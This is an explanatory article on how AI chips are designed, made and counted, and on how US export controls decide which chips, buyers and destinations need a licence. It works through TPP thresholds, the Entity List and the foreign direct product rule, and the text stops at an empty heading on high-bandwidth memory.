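# US export controls on AI chips and the case for international regulation of GPUs

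## What are AI chips, who makes them, and what is an export control?

AI chips are processors built or adapted for the calculations used in artificial intelligence. Technology companies install thousands of them in data centres to train and run systems such as ChatGPT. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, reasoning that a country without them will struggle to build the most capable AI. It has changed the rules repeatedly since then, sometimes tightening them and sometimes allowing more sales.

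Some researchers and campaigners want to go further and regulate AI chips internationally. They want governments to agree on limits to how many of these chips the world makes, or to what anyone may do with them, because they think very capable AI could be dangerous whichever country builds it. National export controls and an international agreement would have different aims, but both depend on the fact that a small number of companies, in a few countries, make nearly all the chips.

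### The basic terms

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip is a chip suited to AI workloads. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Most AI chips, including the H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Earlier GPUs drew images on screens. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialised AI chip. It does little besides the array arithmetic of AI models, while Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep features for other work such as genomics, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

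Training uses a large body of data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chip can usually do both, so a seller cannot easily tell from an order whether the buyer plans to train models or run them.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.3, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. Halving the precision of each number, measured in bits, roughly doubles this speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, so a quoted speed means little without the bit length.

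Compute means computing power. It can refer to the work that a task takes. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second use about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of compute if they run at full speed for ten days. It can also refer to a stock of chips. The world held more than 15 million "H100-equivalents" at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

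Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from published specifications, and real performance can differ. The sales figures are also estimates, because most companies do not publish exact numbers, and the uncertainty often spans a factor of two. Totals in H100-equivalents are good enough to compare countries or companies, but too imprecise for small differences to be meaningful.

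### From design to data centre

To design a GPU, Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. They tailor the layout to one factory process, using technical information supplied by the factory, so a finished design is hard to move to another manufacturer. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer.

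Nvidia dominates this step. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. Google has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running series of findings, shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. But Nvidia has probably kept the lead, since its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its gross margin was close to 75%, meaning that the cost of what it sold came to about a quarter of revenue. A margin that high suggests that its customers have few good alternatives.

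Nvidia does not own the factories that make its chips. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, it sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds the chips on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this with different materials and patterns, building the chips in layers over hundreds of steps, and contamination at any one step can ruin chips across the wafer.

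TSMC earned 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). These figures cover all chips, including those for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. The main exception is Huawei's, which have been made through a separate supply chain since US controls restricted the company's access to TSMC. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

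TSMC depends on lithography machines to project the patterns. For the finest patterns, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons and prints features smaller than a virus. Other companies, including Nikon and Canon of Japan, also make older kinds of lithography machines, but these older machines cannot print the finest patterns in a single pass.

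An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with vertical connections running through it, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three companies make most of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may have taken the lead since then. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein used South Korean export statistics rather than the companies' accounts, so it is uncertain which company leads. For export policy, their ranking matters less than the fact that the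 suppliers are still the same three companies.

In late 2025, memory supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production, and a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

The next step, packaging, joins processor and memory. Manufacturers cut the wafer into individual chips, test them and discard the faulty ones. For an H100, TSMC then mounts the GPU beside its stacks of memory on a thin connecting layer, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers a month, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Other techniques can do a similar job, but companies whose chips TSMC makes usually have TSMC package them too, and a packaging shortage can delay GPUs that have already been fabricated.

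More companies are involved once the chip is packaged. Manufacturers put it on a circuit board and build several boards into a server, with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Many companies, including Dell and Supermicro, sell these servers. The servers go into racks in a data centre, which must supply about 1,000 watts to each chip at full load and roughly as much again for cooling and everything else in the building.

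Ownership is also concentrated at this last stage. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

### How a concentrated step gives a government leverage

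A refusal to sell hurts a buyer only if the buyer cannot get the product from someone else. EUV lithography machines are the clearest example, because only ASML makes them. If the Dutch government withholds an export licence from ASML, the customer cannot get a machine, and without one it is much harder to make chips that compete with TSMC's.

Nvidia has rivals in chip design, but for a government, the number of competitors matters less than how many are subject to its laws. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, and together they shipped about 97% of the capacity in the late-2025 ranking. If the US government refuses a buyer, that buyer has few options besides Huawei and designers too small for the ranking.

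The United States has less direct control over memory and fabrication. Micron is American, but SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and TSMC is Taiwanese. Washington has asked the governments concerned to adopt matching rules, and has also applied its own law abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

A government gains more from such a position the longer the excluded country needs to find a substitute, but a cut-off gives that country a strong reason to pay for its own factories, even inefficient ones. American technology companies also rely on the same plants in Taiwan as everyone else, so an earthquake or a blockade there would stop their supply too. But during the current shortage, sellers lose less money by refusing a customer than they normally would, because other customers are waiting for the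 same chips.

### Licences, lists and destinations

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or before a foreign buyer passes them on. Unlike an outright ban, it allows the government to approve a transfer and attach conditions.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of most commercial goods, while the State Department handles weapons. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the system a permanent legal basis after presidents had kept it going for years under emergency powers. The Act also allows US officials to work abroad, checking buyers before BIS grants a licence and inspecting goods after delivery.

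An exporter must first establish whether the rules apply to its product, and they usually do. In *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, BIS claims authority over everything in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. BIS also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value for most destinations, or more than 10% for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive items there is no minimum. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods with no American parts, which matters a great deal for GPUs that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The rules don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research, so a chip engineer can publish a paper even if competitors in Beijing will read it.

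Not every item that is "subject to the EAR" needs an export licence. An American-made office chair is subject to the EAR, for example, but its maker can ship it to most of the world without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, which includes the most powerful AI chips, selected by their performance.

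The licensing rules cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Suppose a company in Texas ships a server full of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. That shipment is an export. If the Malaysian operator later sends the server to China, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it sells the server to a different company in Kuala Lumpur, that is a transfer within a country, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use inside the same foreign country. Any of these may need a licence. Routing the goods through Singapore does not avoid the rules, because BIS treats a shipment in transit as an export to its final destination. Without control over re-exports and transfers, anyone refused a licence could buy from a middleman in a country that needs none.

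BIS also applies export controls to knowledge. A company that shows controlled chip technology to a foreign engineer in California has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's country, even though nothing has crossed a border.

BIS sorts countries into groups to set rules by destination. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Much of the law on chips and chip-making equipment refers to this group instead of naming China. For instance, BIS's special rule on foreign-made chip-making machines applies to machines bound for "Macau or a destination in Country Group D:5".

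When an exporter applies for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that type of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the particular chip, buyer and intended use. The same application to sell 1,000 GPUs to a Chinese internet firm could therefore have very different chances of success under the two policies. BIS can open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing which chips are on the control list.

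## Why did data centres come to depend on GPUs?

Until the 2010s, data centres ran almost entirely on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that also run laptops. Data centre owners began buying GPUs in large numbers because of neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do far faster than CPUs.

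### What a neural network calculates

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. To get one number in a layer's output, the computer multiplies each input by a parameter, or weight, and adds up the results. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, one for each pairing, so it takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. The computer is multiplying the list of inputs by a matrix, or grid, of weights. When it processes many lists together, it multiplies one matrix by another. The network also applies a simple function to each number between layers, but that takes comparatively few operations.

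Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

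None of the 10,000 outputs of a neural network layer depends on the others, so 10,000 small processing units could each calculate one at the same time. A CPU is poorly suited to this because it has between a few cores and a couple of hundred, and its designers use much of the silicon to make each core run a single sequence of instructions quickly, for example by predicting which way a program will branch. That helps with an operating system, where each step often depends on the last.

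GPU designers use the silicon for arithmetic instead. The H100 has nearly 17,000 simple units. These work in groups of 32, and every unit in a group carries out the same instruction on different numbers. When a program needs the units in a group to do different things, some sit idle. A GPU would run an operating system badly, so AI servers still contain CPUs to manage the work.

### From games to data centres

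The GPU's design comes from computer games. To draw one frame, a GPU calculates the colours of a million or more pixels, and most of those calculations are independent of each other. In the early 2000s some scientists used GPUs for other work, but they had to write their equations as drawing instructions. Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs in a version of the programming language C.

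In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained in about a week on two Nvidia gaming cards. The network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so they put half on each card and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. Engineers of the largest AI clusters still face too little memory on each chip and slow links between chips.

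Nvidia began to design GPUs specifically for AI. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step instead of one pair of numbers at a time. On the H100, the ordinary units perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the tensor cores perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations, roughly 15 times as many. The shorter numbers account for roughly a factor of two, and the tensor cores' specialised design accounts for most of the rest.

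In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training text together, using large matrix multiplications.

Developers could now make good use of far more compute. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much compute to train as AlexNet had 11 years earlier, according to Human Progress. Better chips explain only a small part of that increase. Epoch AI finds that speed per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, which would multiply it by less than 200 over 11 years. Developers got the rest by using many more chips and running them for longer.

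### A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to carry out the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on 100,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2024 data sheet lists the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which half the weights are zero. Without sparsity, the speed halves to about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per chip.

No cluster keeps its chips fully busy, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its H100s' peak speed when it trained Llama 3, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The run then takes

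10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The chips alone would cost $3.4 billion at the H100's release price. They would draw up to 70 megawatts (MW), and the whole data centre perhaps twice that.

By comparison, a server CPU with 64 cores, each performing 32 operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second, delivers about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, making it around 160 times slower than the H100. With 100,000 of these CPUs, the same run would take about 13 years. To finish in a month, the developer would need 16 million of them, and at 300 watts each they would draw nearly 5 gigawatts (GW). Some newer CPUs have small matrix units, which narrow the gap, but not enough for developers to train large models on CPUs.

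A cluster of 100,000 H100s is no longer exceptional. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had about that much computing power in September 2024, when it was the world's largest AI data centre. By March 2025, after an expansion, its hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion and it needed about 300 MW of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, though Musk's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it. If all of Prometheus could work on one job as efficiently as the cluster in the example, it would finish the run in about four days.

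### Memory

When a chip runs a finished model, its speed is often limited by how fast it can move data from memory, rather than by how fast it can do arithmetic. A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot process the whole answer at once as it does a training text. For every new token, it must move the model's parameters from memory to the arithmetic units again.

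A model with 70 billion 16-bit (2-byte) parameters takes up 140 GB. Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100, has 141 GB of memory and can read it at 4,800 GB a second. When serving one user, the chip must read every parameter for each token, so it can produce at most 4,800 ÷ 140 ≈ 34 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion FLOP, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s the chip's arithmetic speed would in principle allow about 7,000 tokens a second. At 34, it uses about 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity.

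Operators get around this by serving many users together. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to 50 users' tokens almost as quickly as to one. Each user still gets at most 34 tokens a second, but the total rises with the number of users until, at around 200, the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A single H200 could not serve that many users with this model, because the parameters leave only 1 GB of memory free and each conversation needs some. The operator would have to divide the model among several chips or store its parameters in 8 bits. Using 8 bits would also double the maximum speed for each user. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which also raises that maximum.

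The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory) and nearly twice the memory capacity. Nvidia says the H200 runs Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, 1.9 times as fast. Its comparison used an H200 handling 32 requests at once and an H100 handling 8, but much of the purpose of the extra memory is to let the chip handle more requests at once.

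H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, so they are a better guide to training than to inference, which also depends on memory bandwidth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6 times. A regulator who limited only the speed of chips would miss much of that growth, and US officials now limit memory bandwidth as well.

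### Links between chips

A model with 1 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2,000 GB, and an H100 holds 80 GB, so a developer must spread one copy of the model over at least 25 chips. In practice it takes more, because training also needs memory for other data. These chips pass intermediate results to each other at every layer. The developer also runs many copies of the model at once on different pieces of text, and after each step all the copies must pool their corrections to the weights before any can continue.

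The links that carry this traffic are much slower than a chip's own memory. An H100 reads its memory at 3,350 GB a second. Nvidia's NVLink connects it to the other GPUs in its server at 900 GB a second, counting both directions, compared with 128 for PCIe, the standard connection inside computers. In a typical H100 cluster, each chip's network connection to other servers carries about 50 GB a second in each direction. Engineers therefore divide the work so that the most frequent exchanges stay within a server. Some data must still cross the slower links, so a cluster of 100,000 chips does less than 100,000 times the work of one.

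Slow links also make it harder to replace good chips with a larger number of weaker ones. In 2022, for example, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's arithmetic speed at a third of the price, so the two cost the same per operation. But Epoch AI points out that a fair comparison must also cover how well the hardware moves data. Three chips have to exchange data that one chip could keep in its own memory, and they need more cables, switches and power.

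### How much AI compute exists

According to Epoch AI, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running. The second figure assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's lower figure from early January 2026 would be consistent with this if it left out the last quarter of 2025.

The computing power that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further within this later period, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales kept to the 2.5-fold trend, the world total would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and 40 million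 by the end of September.

A separate figure suggests a similar or slightly higher total. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That would put the world total at about 44 million. The count includes some sites still under construction, so the capacity in use may have been lower.

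The companies that build the most advanced models use less than half of the AI chips in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for Musk's company. These total about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips then running, though the figures for DeepMind and Meta could be wrong by half or more. OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for users and the rest for research and development, including training.

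AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Their electricity consumption rose 50% that year, according to BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025*, which cites the International Energy Agency (IEA). Consumption by all data centres rose 17%, while global electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power use partly because leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year.

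The IEA also found that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and expected them to invest 75% more in 2026, which would be about $700 billion. Much of this pays for buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so the total overstates spending on AI chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. AI developers, who mostly rent their chips, are also spending much more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

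### How far custom chips have replaced GPUs

With bills this large, companies have a strong reason to design their own chips rather than pay Nvidia's margin. Google has gone furthest, with its TPUs. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of these chips. Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and Anthropic has ordered at least a million, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

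TPUs made up a little over a fifth of the computing power that the five largest sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Their share probably rose to about a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, assuming total shipments grew at their usual rate. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* that the newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Rubin, but he has a commercial interest in promoting it.

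Other companies are at an earlier stage. Amazon has filled a large data centre in Indiana with its own Trainium chips, and Anthropic uses the site. Broadcom has started to ship OpenAI's first chip and has a contract to deploy 1.3 GW of these chips in 2027. It expects to start delivering the first large order of Meta's chips in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

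GPUs still did most of the world's AI work in 2026, though the largest buyers no longer depended on them completely. Nvidia keeps an advantage with smaller customers, who have years of software written for CUDA and cannot afford to design their own chips. The shift to custom chips has a limited effect on export controls because the main companies behind it are also American and rely on the same suppliers as Nvidia. But a law that covered only GPUs would now miss a substantial share of the world's AI compute.

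## Which chips and which sales do the US rules cover?

US export law already covers more than GPUs. BIS's entry for AI chips on the Commerce Control List, 3A090, also covers TPUs, other AI accelerators and reprogrammable chips if they are fast enough. An exporter first measures the chip's performance, then considers the destination, the buyer and the use.

### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

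TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Data sheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so an exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

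The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same TPP for both. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. The H100's maker therefore cannot use the chip's 64-bit TPP of about 4,300, which is based on 67 trillion operations a second. BIS also ignores the speedup from sparsity, which would double the H100's TPP.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
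|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 1,307 × 16 = 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 8,000 |

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS has used both since October 2023 to sort chips into two classes:

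- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Without the density test, a company could avoid the controls by splitting a fast chip into several slower ones. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters. Each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But each piece would also have a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres, so its density would still be about 19, and 3A090.a would still cover it. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600. It couldn't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors either,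 because BIS counts only the area of logic made with non-planar transistors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let exporters notify the bureau of a planned sale of 3A090.b chips and wait for an answer instead of applying for a licence. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a did not qualify.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

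### Why BIS dropped link speed

The first version of the test, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a data exchange speed of exactly 600 GB a second.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both did the arithmetic used in AI models as fast as the originals. Slower links delay training, but engineers can partly work around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In October 2023 it removed link speed from the test, which extended the controls to the A800 and H800.

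### What TPP misses

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the new limits, so neither class covered it. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is as large as the H100's, but much of the arithmetic hardware is disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, so it can produce text faster for a single user. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8 bits, the chip must read 70 GB from memory for each token. The H20 can read 4,000 GB a second, which allows up to 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second, compared with 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 for the H100.

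The H100 is faster than the H20 when serving many users at once. The H20's 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second limit it to about 2,100 tokens a second, which it reaches at 37 users. The H100's limit is about 14,000. On these figures, the H100 produces more tokens than the H20 above around 45 users, although the calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up. The H20 is also much slower for training.

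TPP, like the H100-equivalent, is therefore a better guide to training than to inference. In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then added memory bandwidth to the published rules. It lets officials consider certain sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 and MI325X meet both limits, though the MI325X's TPP is less than 1% below the threshold. The B200 exceeds both. The bandwidth limit affects only how officials review an application, and the definitions of 3A090.a and 3A090.b still don't include memory.

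### Where the chip is going, and who owns the buyer

In October 2022 the licence requirement for AI chips applied to China. A year later BIS extended it to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to stop buyers there from passing chips on. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell AI chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This covers sales to a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Paris, for example.

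For a while, exporters could reasonably doubt whether the ownership test still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced the country list with a worldwide licence requirement. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS settled the ownership question with guidance on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule that November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the same document, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where AI chips need a licence, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the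 sale.

The table shows how the rules apply to an order of 1,000 H200s in December 2026, assuming that no buyer is on the Entity List or rents large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies.

| Buyer | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| French university | No licence |
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence |
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter must report the sale |
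| Internet company in Shanghai, supplied from the United States | Licence, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| The same company, supplied from Taiwan or another foreign country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| The same company's subsidiary in France | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in France.

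### The Entity List

The Entity List names particular companies, universities and other organisations. For most of them, BIS requires a licence for everything subject to its regulations, including products such as office chairs that anyone else in the same country could buy freely.

Adding a Chinese company to the Entity List changes little for the fastest AI chips, because the exporter needs a licence anyway. Listing matters more for products below the thresholds and for companies that are not Chinese-owned. It can also stop a Chinese company from having its own designs made abroad. In October 2023 BIS listed 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips, including the designers Biren and Moore Threads, and extended the licence requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make for them. A Taiwanese foundry then needed a US licence to make even slow chips for them.

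A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change. The suspension was due to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The ownership test for AI chips is separate from this rule, so a Chinese company's subsidiaries needed a licence for those chips throughout.

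### What the buyer will do with it

Some uses require a licence even if the chip, the country and the buyer would not require one. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced such a control for supercomputers in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or half as many at 64 bits, in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would count as a supercomputer. An exporter who knew that a Chinese customer was building such a cluster would have needed a licence even while the H20 was outside 3A090.

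Since November 2026, BIS has also required a licence for AI chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies.

These controls depend on what the exporter knows. A seller can check a chip's TPP on a data sheet, but must often rely on the customer to say how they will use the chip.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, so US law applies to the chip through the foreign direct product rule.

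The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies its regulations to a foreign-made AI chip if the chip is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is itself such a product. Advanced foundries use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and the foundries' customers design chips with American software. BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to make a chip above the thresholds without any of these. In practice, the rule covers every AI chip that TSMC makes, including those it makes for companies with no American owners.

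TSMC has good reason to comply. If the United States stopped it from buying American machines, spare parts and software, it would struggle to keep its most advanced factories running.

The rule first covered only AI chips bound for China, but now applies to every destination. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Under the current rule, an H100 can go from Taiwan to Germany without a licence, but US law still applies if its German owner later wants to sell it to China.

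### High-bandwidth memory

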